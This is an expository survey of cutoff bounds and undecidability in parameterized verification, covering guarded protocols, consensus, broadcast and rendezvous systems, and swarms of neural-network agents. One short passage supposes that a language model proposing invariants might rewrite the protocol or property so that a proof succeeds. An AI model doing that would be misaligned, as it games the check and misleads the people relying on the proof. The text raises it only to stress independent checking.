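A cutoff for a class of systems has to be large enough for the worst system in the class. For example, the bound of |B| + k + 1 for disjunctive guards is tight because one specially built controller needs that many processes, but the bound also applies to ordinary templates that need far fewer. Abdulla, Haziza and Holík report in *All for the Price of Few* that cutoffs that grow with the template would make verification intractable on most of their examples. Several methods therefore calculate a bound for each system separately.

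### When larger instances add nothing new

One could check instances of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, record the set of local states the processes reach, and stop when larger instances add nothing to it. In many systems monotonicity holds, so this set never shrinks as the size increases. The template has finitely many states, so the set must stop growing for good at some size, but recognising that size is difficult.

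Suppose the processes play a knockout tournament. All start with no wins. When two processes with the same number of wins meet, one gains a win and the other is permanently out. A process with ten wins stops playing. The template has only 12 states, but reaching one win requires two processes, reaching two wins requires four, and reaching ten wins requires 1,024. A search through increasing sizes first finds a process with nine wins at size 512, finds no new states at the next 511 sizes, and then finds a process with ten wins at size 1,024. Anyone who stopped after a hundred sizes with no new states would wrongly conclude that ten wins are impossible.

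Kaiser, Kroening and Wahl (2010), in *Dynamic Cutoff Detection in Parameterized Concurrent Programs*, avoid this mistake for programs in which any number of threads communicate through shared variables. They look for the combinations of shared values and one thread's local state that can occur. When adding threads stops producing new combinations, a backward search can determine whether any missing combination could still appear. The search starts from a missing combination and works out what must have come before it, with as many threads as necessary.

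In the tournament, a process can reach ten wins only if two processes have nine, which requires four with eight, and so on back to 1,024 processes with none. That is a possible starting state, so ten wins are reachable and the pause was misleading. If the designer deletes the rule that lets two processes with nine wins meet, no process can reach ten wins. The backward search then ends immediately, which proves that 512 is a cutoff.

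### View abstraction

Abdulla and colleagues use a different stopping test, which needs no backward search. It is based on views. A view is what is left of a state of the whole system after one deletes all but at most k processes. Starting with k = 1, the algorithm does the following:

1. Search the real instances with up to k processes. If one of them reaches a bad state, report a fault.
2. Let V be the set of all views of the starting states. Take every state, of any size, whose views all belong to V, make every possible move from it, and add the views of the resulting states to V. Repeat until V stops growing.
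3. If no bad state can be put together from the views in V, report that the system is correct at every size. Otherwise, increase k by one and start again.

Abdulla and colleagues prove that the second step needs only states with at most k + 1 processes when processes move one at a time under conjunctive or disjunctive guards, even though the step appears to involve infinitely many states. Suppose a move in a large state produces a new view of k processes. The process that moved must be one of them, or the view would not have changed. We can then delete all the other processes, except one that may be needed to satisfy a disjunctive guard. If m + 1 processes can move together, the limit becomes k + m.

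The lock with guards shows how the test works. With k = 1, V contains a single idle process, a single trying one and a single critical one. These views do not restrict how states combine, so they allow a state with two critical processes, and the test fails. With k = 2, V grows from a pair of idle processes to every pair except two critical ones. Ignoring order, seven states of three processes contain only these pairs. In each, a trying process can enter only if no other process is critical, so no move produces a critical pair. V therefore stops growing, and the lock is safe at every size.

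This conclusion is sound because V describes an inductive invariant. All views of the starting states are in V, and every move from a state whose views are in V leads to another state whose views are in V. Pnueli and colleagues also obtained invariants about small groups of processes, but they guessed them from a small instance and then checked them.

A pause like the one in the tournament cannot make this test wrongly declare a system safe. Even with k = 1, once V contains a process with nine wins, one can build a state with two such processes, and their meeting adds a process with ten wins to V. If ten wins count as a fault, the algorithm therefore cannot declare the tournament safe. It keeps increasing k until it finds the fault in the real instance of size 1,024.

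The main example in the paper is Burns' mutual exclusion protocol, in which the processes are arranged in a line. A process raises its flag if no process to its left has a raised flag, checks to its left again, and then waits until no process to its right has a raised flag. The protocol uses both kinds of guard, and the guards depend on position, so Emerson and Kahlon's cutoffs do not cover it. Each process has six local states, which gives 36 ordered pairs. The algorithm stops at k = 2 with 34 of these pairs in V. In the two missing pairs, one process is critical and another somewhere to its right is critical or about to become critical.

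Results for some of the other benchmarks show how much k can vary:

| System | Final k | Time |
|---|---|---|
| MOESI cache protocol | 1 | 0.01 s |
| Szymanski's mutual exclusion protocol | 2 | 0.02 s |
| Critical section, as a Petri net | 5 | 0.01 s |
| German's cache protocol | 6 | 15.3 s |
| Kanban, a Petri net | at least 20 | did not finish |

A Petri net is a model that records only how many items are in each place. Each move takes a fixed number of items from some places and adds a fixed number to others. The algorithm finished on 14 of the 15 benchmarks, and k was at most 2 for 12 of those 14. For German's protocol, V contained 1,890 views, and the algorithm had to examine 15,567 states built from them.

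V can contain views that no real instance ever reaches. If those views allow a bad state, the test fails even on a correct system, and the algorithm must try a larger k. Abdulla and colleagues prove that for Petri nets and several related classes some k always succeeds. With conjunctive guards there is no such guarantee, so the algorithm may run forever on a correct system. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual choice in the field as one between methods that cover large classes but may never finish and methods that always finish but cover only carefully restricted classes.

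The cutoffs for guarded protocols assume that a process checks all the others in a single step. View abstraction can also work without this assumption. Real code usually checks the processes one after another in a loop, and a process that has already passed the check may change state before the loop ends. Abdulla and colleagues add to each state a record of which processes each unfinished loop has checked, and prove that k + 1 processes are still enough.

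### Consensus algorithms: five or seven processes

Consensus algorithms such as Paxos make a group of processes agree on one of their input values. Their guards count messages, for example by requiring messages from a majority, so the cutoffs for guarded protocols do not apply. *Cutoff Bounds for Consensus Algorithms* (Marić, Sprenger and Basin, 2017) proves a cutoff bound for a class of these algorithms. The bound depends on the fractions used in each algorithm's guards, such as one half for a majority.

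One of their examples is the 1/3-rule algorithm. In every round, each process sends its current value to all the others. A process that receives values from more than two thirds of the processes adopts the most frequent value, breaking ties by choosing the smallest. If all the values it received are equal, it also decides on that value.

The algorithm is correct for every number of processes if and only if it is correct for exactly 2d + 1, where d is the lowest common denominator of its thresholds. To calculate d, one first halves the threshold of any rule that selects the most frequent value. For the 1/3-rule algorithm, this gives the fractions 2/3 and 1/3, so d = 3 and the bound is 7. Paxos needs only majorities, so d = 2 and the bound is 5.

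The proof uses the fact that such an algorithm can test only whether a count exceeds certain fractions of the total. Suppose 5 of 13 processes hold the value 0 and 8 hold the value 1. Both counts are between one third and two thirds of 13. With seven processes, counts of 3 and 4 are also between one third and two thirds of the total, so the smaller instance can represent the larger one.

Six processes would not be enough for every case. In a large instance, more than two thirds of the processes can hold 0 while one holds 1 and another has no value. More than two thirds means at least five processes whether there are six or seven in total, so a system of six has room for only one of the other two, while a system of seven has room for both.

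The instances must also stay matched from round to round, which is harder to prove. If one of the 13 processes switches from 0 to 1, the number holding 1 rises to nine, which is more than two thirds. In the instance of seven, two processes have to switch to raise that number from three to five. Marić and colleagues therefore allow the smaller instance to differ from the larger one in ways that preserve the kind of fault they are looking for.

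They also show that for algorithms without random choices it is enough to check the inputs 0 and 1, as it is for sorting networks. For termination, this requires that no round combine a rule that picks the smallest value with one that needs all values to be equal. They give an algorithm that breaks this restriction and always finishes within four rounds when there are two possible inputs, but may never finish when there are more.

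Marić and colleagues apply the theorem to nine algorithms. The bound is 7 for the 1/3-rule algorithm and 5 for the other eight. They check agreement and termination separately with Spin, and each check takes at most 1.2 seconds. Termination depends on assumptions about communication, for example that every process hears from the same large enough group in some later round.

Marić and colleagues also cite a study of 198 bug reports for distributed systems, which found that three or fewer processes could trigger 98% of the bugs. This supports testing small instances, but it doesn't account for the other 2% or for bugs that nobody reported. For the algorithms it covers, the theorem rules out both, but only for faults in the design, not the code.

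### Bounding the length of a run

The theorem allows processes to crash and messages to get lost, but it does not cover Byzantine faults, in which a process may behave arbitrarily. Algorithms that tolerate Byzantine faults often have thresholds with denominators from 3 to 7, so even if the theorem extended to them, the bound could reach 15 processes, which may be too many to model check. *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (Konnov, Lazić and colleagues, 2016) instead bounds the length of a counterexample and puts no limit on the number of processes.

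A typical algorithm of this kind is a broadcast protocol for n processes, of which at most t < n/3 are faulty. A process that has a message to broadcast sends an echo to everyone. A process that receives echoes from t + 1 others also sends one, because at least one of them is not faulty. A process that receives n − t echoes accepts the message.

Konnov and colleagues record only how many correct processes are in each local state and how many of them have sent each type of message. If a thousand processes make the same move one after another, they treat this as a single step. Then they shorten any run as follows:

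1. Cut the run wherever a guard becomes true or false. The number of messages sent never decreases, so this happens at most once for each guard.
2. Cut it again at the moments that matter for the property, such as when something that must happen eventually does happen.
3. Within each segment, rearrange the moves so that equal ones are next to each other, and merge them.

After this, each segment has at most six steps for each rule in the template. With ten rules, that is at most 60 steps, regardless of the number of processes.

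Rearranging the moves can violate the property being checked. Suppose the property requires that at least one process always be in a certain state, and only one process is there. If a second process arrives before the first leaves, the state is never empty, but swapping these two moves would leave it empty for a moment. Konnov and colleagues therefore shift sequences of moves by single processes to the beginning of a segment, choosing the sequences so that such conditions stay true throughout.

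For a liveness property, the counterexample can be a finite run followed by a loop that repeats for ever. The same construction shortens both parts. A solver then searches for a short run of each possible shape. The unknowns are n, t, the actual number of faults and the number of processes that make each move. If the solver finds no solution, the algorithm is correct for every permitted combination of these numbers.

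The broadcast protocol can fail outside the permitted combinations. A correct process should accept a message only if some correct process had one to broadcast. Suppose n = 4 and t = 1, but two processes are faulty instead of one. If both faulty processes send an echo to a correct process, it sends one too. That makes three echoes, which is the n − t needed for acceptance, so a correct process can accept a message that no correct process broadcast.

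Konnov and colleagues verified safety and liveness for all ten published algorithms they tested in less than a day. Earlier automatic methods had verified liveness for only the two simplest. For two of the algorithms, their tool also found counterexamples in exactly the cases predicted in the literature, when there are too few correct processes to reach agreement in one step. The method works only if processes never send messages inside a loop, and it covers only a restricted set of temporal formulas.

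### Asking whether any bound exists

In *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, Horn and Sangnier (2020) study rendezvous protocols, in which two processes meet and change state together. All processes start in the same state. They ask whether there is a size B such that, for every size from B upwards, some run brings all the processes to a given final state, even if this fails at smaller sizes. This property refers to every process at once, so it is not k-indexed.

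Suppose the only rule lets two starting processes meet and both finish. All processes can finish if their number is even, but one is left over if it is odd, so B does not exist. Now suppose there are two more rules. When two starting processes meet, one can instead finish while the other becomes a helper, and when a helper meets a starting process, both can finish. Three processes can then all finish. Every number from 2 upwards is a sum of twos and threes, so B = 2.

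Horn and Sangnier prove a general version of this argument. If n processes can all finish, and so can n + 1, then B exists and n² is large enough. Dividing any number of processes that is at least n² by n gives a quotient of at least n and a remainder less than n. The processes can therefore form groups of n, with each leftover process joining a different group. Each group then has n or n + 1 processes and can finish on its own.

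This gives a way to confirm that B exists, but not a limit on how long to search for n. Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin (2020), in *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols Is Easy*, show that the search is unnecessary. For protocols in which no process can return to a state it has left, such as the two above, it is enough to solve two sets of equations for how often each rule is used to bring one process to the final state:

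- In one solution the numbers may be fractions, but not negative.
- In the other they must be whole numbers, but may be negative. This solution may use only rules that the fractional one also uses.

With only the pairing rule, half a use per process solves the fractional equations, but no whole number of uses moves exactly one process. With the helper rules, using each helper rule once and the pairing rule minus one times moves 3 − 2 = 1 process. Both sets of equations then have solutions, so B exists.

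Balasubramanian and colleagues extend this method to all rendezvous protocols without a leader, which is a single process with its own template. They prove that the question is P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest questions an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. Horn and Sangnier had shown only that exponential space is enough for these protocols. For protocols with a leader, they proved that the question is as hard as deciding whether a Petri net can reach a given state, and no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time of that problem.

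Balasubramanian and colleagues' best general upper bound on B is exponential in a polynomial of the protocol's size, and they describe it as almost tight. A designer may therefore learn quickly that a protocol works from size B onwards, even though B is far too large to model check.

### Learning an invariant from small instances

View abstraction constructs its own invariant, but an invariant can come from any source if it meets the three conditions for an inductive invariant: it holds at the start, every step preserves it, and it implies the property. Tools such as I4 and IC3PO generalise an invariant from small instances of protocols like those engineers verify with Ivy, then use a solver to check it for every size. A language model can also propose an invariant. The model doesn't have to be reliable, because the proof depends only on those three conditions.

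The tournament shows why this check is necessary. A tool or a language model that has examined all instances with up to 1,000 processes might propose that no process ever has ten wins. This property holds in all those instances but fails the check, because a state in which two processes have nine wins satisfies it and the next step can violate it. Adding the condition that at most one process has nine wins does not help, because two processes with eight wins can meet and produce another one with nine. No further condition can make the proposed property pass, because an instance with 1,024 processes can produce a process with ten wins.

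The result also depends on the protocol description and the property given to the solver. If a language model rewrites either one to make the proof succeed, the proof applies to the new version, and someone still has to show that the new version matches the original.

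## Systems with no usable bound

Apt and Kozen were the first to prove the parameterized model checking problem undecidable, in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (1986). To see why it is undecidable, suppose the instance of size n runs a fixed computer program for n steps and reports a fault if the program halts. Model checking can handle any one instance, because each instance runs the program for only n steps. But the whole family is correct exactly if the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

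Each instance in this family has to encode its own size. The problem is still undecidable for identical processes that have no access to the number of processes. Suzuki proved this in 1988 for finite-state processes that pass a token with two possible values round a one-way ring. If the token carried no value, a ring of five processes would be enough to check many properties.

### A ring that works as a computer

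The proof uses counter machines. A counter machine has two counters, each holding a whole number, and a finite list of instructions. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another instruction if a counter is zero, or halt. These machines can carry out any computation.

A ring can imitate a counter machine. The process that starts with the token becomes the controller and keeps track of the current instruction. Every other process stores one bit for each counter. The value of a counter is the number of processes whose bit for it is 1, so a ring of n processes can count up to n − 1.

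The controller needs six commands: add one, subtract one and test for zero, for each of the two counters. Since the token holds only one bit, each command takes four laps:

1. In the first three laps, the token carries the three bits of the command's number. The memory processes remember them and pass the token on unchanged.
2. In the fourth lap, the token sets out with the value 0. The first process that can carry out the command does so and changes the token to 1. The others pass it on.

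Suppose counter 1 is 2 in a ring of five, so the memory processes hold 1, 1, 0 and 0. The controller sends the command to add one. In the fourth lap, the first two memory processes pass the token on, and the third changes both its own bit and the token to 1. The token returns to the controller with a 1, which signals that the command succeeded. For a zero test, any process whose bit is 1 changes the token to 1, so a token that returns with a 0 means the counter is zero. If the token returns with a 0 after a command to add one, the memory is full, and the controller gives up.

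A machine that halts does so after finitely many steps, so its counters reach some largest value. Every ring with more processes than that value reaches the halt instruction, while smaller rings run out of memory first. So the property "the controller never reaches the halt instruction" holds at every size exactly when the machine never halts. If the machine counts to a million and then halts, all rings up to size 1,000,000 satisfy the property and the ring of size 1,000,001 violates it.

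Because the problem is undecidable, any computable formula that bounds the first failing size in terms of the template must be wrong for some template, which passes every check up to the proposed size and fails at a larger one. Even a single template can be very hard to verify. For example, a machine can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and proving that the ring that simulates it is correct at every size would amount to proving Goldbach's conjecture.

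### Other ways to send a message

The two-valued token causes trouble because processes can use it to send messages of their choice. They can also do this with a blank token if they can choose its direction. Aminof and colleagues build a counter machine in a two-way ring whose processes choose which way to send the token and from which side to accept it. Each clockwise lap of the token moves all the memory processes on to the next of the six commands. When the right command comes up, the controller sends the token anticlockwise instead. Each memory process passes the token on unless it can carry out the command, in which case it does so and sends the token back the way it came. If the token comes all the way round, no process could carry out the command. When the command is a zero test, this means the counter is zero.

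The problem is therefore undecidable for two-way rings, even for properties of one process. Emerson and Kahlon's cutoffs for such rings must depend on the extra restrictions they place on the template.

Aminof and colleagues still prove undecidability when processes can choose only where to send the token, or only where to receive it from, though for certain other networks and for properties of nine processes. When processes choose where to send the token, one of the nine is the controller. The other eight report results, four for each counter: "added", "subtracted", "zero" and "not zero". A memory process has no way to determine the controller's command, so it guesses, acts on the guess and sends the token to the matching reporter. The property excludes runs in which the controller gets the token back from the wrong reporter.

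Assumptions about the environment can also let processes communicate. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) considers a ring with a blank token in which all processes can read the same input from outside. Suppose the designer assumes that this input is 0 whenever a process sends the token from one state, and 1 whenever it does so from another. The process that receives the token can then read the sender's choice from the input, so the problem is undecidable again.

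Systems with disjunctive guards have a cutoff when every process can check all the others. *Parameterized model checking of rendezvous systems* (Aminof, Kotek and colleagues, 2017) proves that the problem becomes undecidable when each process in a ring can check only the one before it. In the proof, processes display the number of the current instruction and a flag that records whether any process has carried it out. When the process before it displays a new number, a memory process copies the number, carries out the instruction if it can and if no other process has yet done so, and sets its own flag. The information travels round the ring as it would on a token.

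Even when every process can check all the others, some branching-time properties make the problem undecidable for disjunctive guards. The same is true of rendezvous systems, in which processes meet in pairs and change state together. A controller in a rendezvous system can meet a process whose bit is 1, but it cannot detect that none exists. Aminof, Kotek and colleagues let the controller guess whether the counter is zero and use the property to check the guess. The property can express that no continuation from a given point subtracts one from the counter, and it is written to exclude runs in which the controller guessed wrongly.

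### Properties that can count processes

Rendezvous systems are easier to verify if the property is linear-time and refers to one process. The problem is then decidable when any two processes can meet, but Aminof, Kotek and colleagues prove that there may still be no cutoff. Their proof uses a template for which, in a system of n + 1 processes, one process can go back and forth between two states n times but no more. Such a template could have the states resting, active and retired. When two resting processes meet, one becomes active and the other retires permanently. An active process can go back to resting.

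Each time a process becomes active, it uses up another process. The property "no process becomes active more than 100 times" therefore holds with up to 101 processes and fails with 102. Replacing 100 with a larger number increases the number of processes needed for the property to fail, so checking up to any single size is not enough for all such properties, even though the template stays the same.

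An algorithm can still check these properties because it doesn't have to work with any particular size. If there is no controller, one small automaton describes everything a process can do across systems of all sizes. In the example, this automaton can switch between resting and active any number of times. It can become active 101 times, so the property fails at some size, which the algorithm doesn't need to find. For a fixed property, the check takes time polynomial in the size of the template.

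When a system has a controller, a finite automaton may not be enough. In another example from the same paper, a controller goes round one loop any number of times, then round a second loop at most as many times. A finite automaton cannot count an unlimited number of laps. Aminof, Kotek and colleagues prove that whenever these properties have a cutoff, such an automaton exists, so this system has no cutoff either. The problem is still decidable, but in the worst case every algorithm needs memory exponential in the size of the system's description.

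Some of the token-passing networks that Clarke and colleagues study also have no single cutoff that works for formulas of every length. For any proposed cutoff c, there is a branching-time formula with c levels of nesting that holds in every network of the family up to size c but fails in the next larger one.

Small changes to a question can affect its difficulty as much as changes to the system. Balasubramanian and colleagues compare two questions about rendezvous systems. Deciding whether, for some number of processes, the system can end up with *at least* one process in a given state takes polynomial time. Deciding whether it can end up with *exactly* one there is as hard as the reachability problem for Petri nets, which no algorithm can solve in time bounded by a fixed tower of exponentials. The second question is harder because all the other processes must end up outside that state.

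Checking all sizes is not always harder than checking one. Horn and Sangnier explain that an algorithm that may choose the number of processes can add more whenever it needs them to build a faulty run, while with a fixed number it has to keep track of how many are left.

Some systems without a cutoff still have a weaker guarantee that, however many processes start, all but a limited number can finish. For example, if the only rule lets two starting processes meet and both finish, an odd number of processes always leaves at least one unfinished, but all the others can finish. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that, for systems without a leader, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether this guarantee holds.

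### Cutoffs that exist but that nobody can calculate

The token-passing networks of Aminof and colleagues have a cutoff for each number k of observed processes, but for some families of networks no algorithm can calculate it from k.

We can define a family of networks by numbering all counter machines, starting from 2. If machine k halts after s steps, the family contains a network of k + s processes, in which k processes pass a token round a one-way ring and the other s never receive it. If machine k never halts, the family contains no network with a ring of k processes. We can easily check whether a given network belongs to the family by running machine k for s steps.

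The property "for any k processes, the token does not circulate forever among exactly those k" fails only in the network for machine k, if that network exists. A cutoff for k observed processes must therefore be at least k + s. If an algorithm could calculate such a cutoff, we could run machine k for that many steps, and if it had not halted by then, it never would. This would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

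A cutoff still exists for each k, because finitely many networks are enough to represent the whole family. Finding those networks requires knowing which views (possible token routes among k chosen processes) occur in the family, and here that depends on which machines halt. For any particular k, a correct program exists with the right cutoff written into it, but no general method can find that cutoff.

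Aminof and colleagues prove a similar result for branching-time properties of only two processes, where no algorithm can calculate the cutoff from the depth of nesting.

### Bounds too large to check

In a broadcast, one process sends a message and all the others react at the same moment. Esparza, Finkel and Mayr proved in 1999 that an algorithm can decide whether, for some number of identical processes communicating by broadcast, at least one can reach a bad state. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (2014) sketches the proof, which uses only the number of processes in each state.

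An additional process never blocks a broadcast, because it reacts like the others. So if some list of counts can lead to the bad state, every larger list can too. The algorithm searches backwards from "one process is in the bad state" and collects the smallest lists that can lead there. The search must end, because any infinite sequence of lists contains one that is at least as large, in every entry, as an earlier one, and such a list adds nothing new. If the bad state is reachable, the search also finds the smallest number of starting processes that can reach it.

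This number can be much larger than the template. Jaber and colleagues give an example with an inner cycle of three states and an outer cycle of five. At the start, one process enters the inner cycle and all the others enter the outer cycle, each at the first state. At each later broadcast, the sender, which is one of the outer processes, leaves its cycle for good, and every other process on a cycle moves one state forward. A process can reach the bad state only when the inner process and an outer process are both in the last state of their cycles.

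| Broadcasts after the start | Inner process (3 states) | Outer processes (5 states) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | second state | last state |
| 9 | first state | last state |
| 14 | last state | last state |

The cycles first line up after 14 broadcasts, which use up 14 processes. One more process must still be on the outer cycle, and one is on the inner cycle, so the system needs 16 processes to reach the bad state. With 15, the last outer process drops out just before it could get there. For cycles of lengths p and q with no common factor, the system needs pq + 1 processes, so cycles of 99 and 100 states would need 9,901.

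For other broadcast protocols, *Keeping a Crowd Safe* reports that the time needed to decide whether a bad state is reachable grows faster than any primitive recursive function. A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Such functions include powers, and towers of powers whose height depends on the input.

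One function that outgrows every primitive recursive function comes from a list that starts with doubling. Given n, each later function applies the previous one n times, starting from 1, so the second gives 2ⁿ and the third gives a tower of n twos. Every function in the list is primitive recursive, but the function that applies the nth one to n is not. Its first three values are 2, 4 and 16, and its fourth is a tower of 65,536 twos.

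The lower bound on time does not depend on any unproved assumption, and it implies that no primitive recursive function of the template's size can give a cutoff. If one did, we could check the instance of the cutoff size in primitive recursive time, which the lower bound rules out. Jaber and colleagues also conclude that cutoffs for broadcast protocols must grow this fast.

Practical systems can be easier to check than the worst case. Jaber and colleagues give conditions under which checking a system of m processes is enough to tell whether m processes can ever be in a bad state together in a system of any size. Roughly, a process must be able to reach that state without needing others to be in particular states. Seven models of applications, including a lock service and a landing protocol for small aircraft, meet the conditions. Their cutoffs range from 2 to 5, and the slowest check takes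 17.1 seconds. Without the cutoffs, checks of instances with more than nine processes exceeded the 30-minute limit.

According to *The Power of Well-Structured Systems* (2014), an algorithm can decide whether every run of a broadcast protocol from a given starting state ends, but not whether every run ends from all starting states.

If broadcasts reach only a process's neighbours and the network can have any shape, even whether a process can reach a bad state is undecidable. *Phase-Bounded Broadcast Networks over Topologies of Communication* (2024) limits how often a process can alternate between phases of sending and phases of receiving, with the aim of making the problem decidable. The problem stays undecidable when the limit is more than six phases. With a limit of one phase, it is enough to check networks in which every other process is a direct neighbour of a central one, and with a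 limit of two, trees up to a certain height.

Limiting the depth of the network itself also makes the problem decidable, though still very hard. *The Complexity of Nested Reset Counter Systems* (2026) determines the exact difficulty for each depth, using a scale of fast-growing functions that extends the list above beyond all finite positions.

| Premise | System that drops it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
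| The token carries no message | One-way ring with a two-valued token | Undecidable |
| Processes cannot choose the token's direction | Two-way ring with a blank token | Undecidable |
| Every process can check all the others | One-way ring with disjunctive guards | Undecidable |
| Properties have limited nesting | Some token-passing networks with branching-time properties | No single cutoff |
| One can work out which views occur in the family | Some families of token-passing networks | A cutoff for each k, but no algorithm that calculates it from k |
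| Helping another process does not use a process up | Rendezvous systems with linear-time properties of one process | Decidable, but sometimes without a cutoff |
| Each move changes the states of only a few processes | Broadcast protocols | Cutoffs that grow faster than any primitive recursive function |

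## Many copies of one neural network

So far, whether a system has a cutoff has depended mostly on how its processes communicate, and much less on what each one computes. The template could therefore be a trained neural network, and the size would be the number of copies. Some of the classical bounds then apply, even if nobody understands how the network works.

### The network as a process template

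Suppose a warehouse has any number of identical delivery robots, each controlled by a copy of the same neural network. Two narrow corridors, A and B, meet end to end. Ordinary traffic-control software lets a robot enter a corridor only if no other robot is in it, and the network determines when a robot requests a corridor. If a robot in A requests B while another in B requests A, both may wait forever. Whether this can happen depends on the routes the network produces, which an engineer cannot determine by inspecting its weights.

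A computer stores each of the network's numbers in a fixed number of bits, so if the network's memory also has a fixed size, a robot has only finitely many states. The weights determine its possible moves from each state. The robot is then a process template with conjunctive guards, for which the cutoff is k + 1. The proof deletes processes from a run, and it works regardless of how many states the template has or what they represent. The blockage in the corridors involves two robots, so if it can never happen with three, it can never happen with more. Similarly, the bound for rings with a blank token is 2k, so four robots are enough to check a property of any two.

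This is an inference from the classical theorems, which do not mention neural networks. For the corridors, it depends on several conditions:

- All robots have the same weights and start in the same state, outside the corridors. If they go on learning, their weights count as part of their memory.
- One robot moves at a time, and robots affect each other only through the controller. The theorems of Außerlechner and colleagues allow each process to receive inputs from outside, so a robot may have a camera, but the camera must not show the other robots.
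- If the controller refuses a request, the robot simply waits. If the network could react to a refusal, it would have a move that requires another robot to be in the corridor, which is a disjunctive guard.
- The property refers to k robots and does not use the operator X.

In a ring, the network must not control what the token carries or where it goes, and it must always pass the token on eventually. A trained network might keep the token forever, so a timer outside the network would have to force the token onward. The timer adds states to the template, but the bound of 2k does not depend on the number of states.

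A cutoff limits the number of copies to check, but checking them can still be infeasible. If each robot's state takes up 16 bits, three robots have up to 2⁴⁸ global states, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) reported that model checkers of the time could handle around 10¹⁵ states and beyond. With 1,000 bits per robot, three robots have up to about 10⁹⁰³ states, far too many to search one by one.

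### Where the size of the network matters

The bounds for disjunctive guards are much less useful for networks because they grow with the number of states in the template. If a robot's state consists of 16 bits that other robots can see, the template has 65,536 states. The cutoff for a property of one robot is then |B| + k + 1 = 65,538, and each additional bit roughly doubles it.

The bound of |G| + k + 1 from Jacobs and Sakr counts guards instead of states, so private memory does not affect it. If the robots react to only one fact about each other, such as that some other robot is calling for help, checking three robots is enough, however large the network is. But if the network can react differently to each of the 65,536 visible patterns, there are 65,536 guards and the bound is again 65,538.

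A sensor that detects whether another robot is charging also causes difficulty, because a network can normally act on either reading. Acting on "yes" amounts to a disjunctive guard and acting on "no" to a conjunctive one, and the problem is undecidable in general for systems with both kinds. The designer could avoid this by ensuring that everything a robot can do after a "no" is also possible after a "yes".

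The extra conditions for liveness properties under a fair scheduler are also hard for a network to meet. A robot would have to clear its memory regularly to keep returning to its initial state. For global deadlocks, the general bound of 2|B| − 2 is 131,070 for a 16-bit state. The smaller bounds for local deadlocks mostly assume that each guard excludes only one state, but a guard that excludes robots in corridor A excludes a separate state for every combination of memory contents that a robot can have there.

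### Swarms that follow written rules

Research on swarms of any size began with agents that follow written rules. In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2013 model, an agent performs some actions alone and other actions only together with all the other agents. The cutoff is the number of agents that the property mentions, whatever the size of the agent template. A larger system can reproduce any run of the small one by having each additional agent copy agent 1. Whenever all agents have to act together, the copies are in the same state as agent 1, so they can join in.

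They apply this to robots that move along parallel tracks and should stop at positions 2 to 4. Each robot's position sensor can be off by one, and the robot stops when it reads 3 or more. The property to check is that a stopped robot knows that every other robot is in the right region. A robot "knows" this if it is true in every reachable global state in which the robot's own state is the same. The tool checked two robots in under 0.1 seconds, which proves the property for any larger number. An ordinary check of 90 robots had not finished building the model after an hour.

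Swarms in which robots also interact with a changing environment are harder to verify, and some have no cutoff. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, therefore search for a cutoff for each swarm separately, using a procedure that may never finish. They replace all the robots that the property does not mention with one abstract agent, which records only the local states those robots occupy. If a system of c robots can match the abstract system closely enough, c is a cutoff.

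Their example is the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep robots close together. A robot that loses contact with the others turns round, and one that regains contact turns left or right at random. On a five-by-five grid whose opposite edges join, every robot should be in contact infinitely often. This holds for two robots but not for three, because two can set off east together while the third sets off west, loses contact and turns round. All three then travel east at the same speed, so the third never catches up. The procedure took about nine minutes to find that 3 is a cutoff, so the algorithm also fails for every larger swarm. Checking three robots took 15 seconds and checking five took 197 seconds, but checking seven ran out of time.

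A designer may not mind if a swarm fails when it is too small. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio look for an emergence threshold, a size from which a property holds in every larger swarm. Their procedure always finishes. For each property, it calculates a size beyond which adding robots cannot change the answer. They apply it to the beta algorithm, another method for gathering robots, to check whether every robot knows that the whole swarm will eventually become and remain connected. The calculated size is 16, and they conclude that the property fails for every swarm of 16 or more robots.

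In the field, engineers can instead check only the robots that are present. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight drones. Each drone repeatedly calculated where it could be during the next four seconds, broadcast the result and compared it with the others' results. Each check took about half a second, most of it spent broadcasting. This can prevent collisions during a flight, but it proves nothing about a larger swarm. Only 1% of the 330 swarm research papers they surveyed reported outdoor experiments with more than three drones.

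### A neural network in every agent

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) models swarms of any size whose agents use neural networks. A network converts an agent's state and the state of the environment into a percept, such as "willing to guard". Written rules then determine which actions the percept allows and how the agent's state changes. All agents act at the same time. Each can detect which actions occurred, but not who performed them or how many agents did.

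The example is a game in which agents guard a colony. Health ranges from 0 to 4, and every agent starts with 3. An agent that guards loses 2 points of health. An agent that rests gains 1 point if someone is guarding and loses 3 if nobody is. Four agents with a shared network learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network takes the agent's health as its only input, has two hidden layers of four neurons each, and estimates the value of resting and of guarding.

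Kouvaros and colleagues check properties of systems with any number of agents by using an abstraction like the one for robot swarms. They call its abstract agent the "zero-one" agent. A property that mentions m agents and must hold on every run is true at every size from m upwards exactly when it is true of both the abstract system and the real system with m agents. For a property that must hold on some run, they find the smallest real system that can match the abstract one for the required number of steps, and check every size up to that one.

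A tool called VENMAS translates each check into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each hidden neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can record which case applies. The properties cover only a fixed number of steps because the problem is undecidable for these agents when the number of steps is unlimited. This undecidability is consistent with the argument about the warehouse robots because agents in this model may use real numbers and have infinitely many states.

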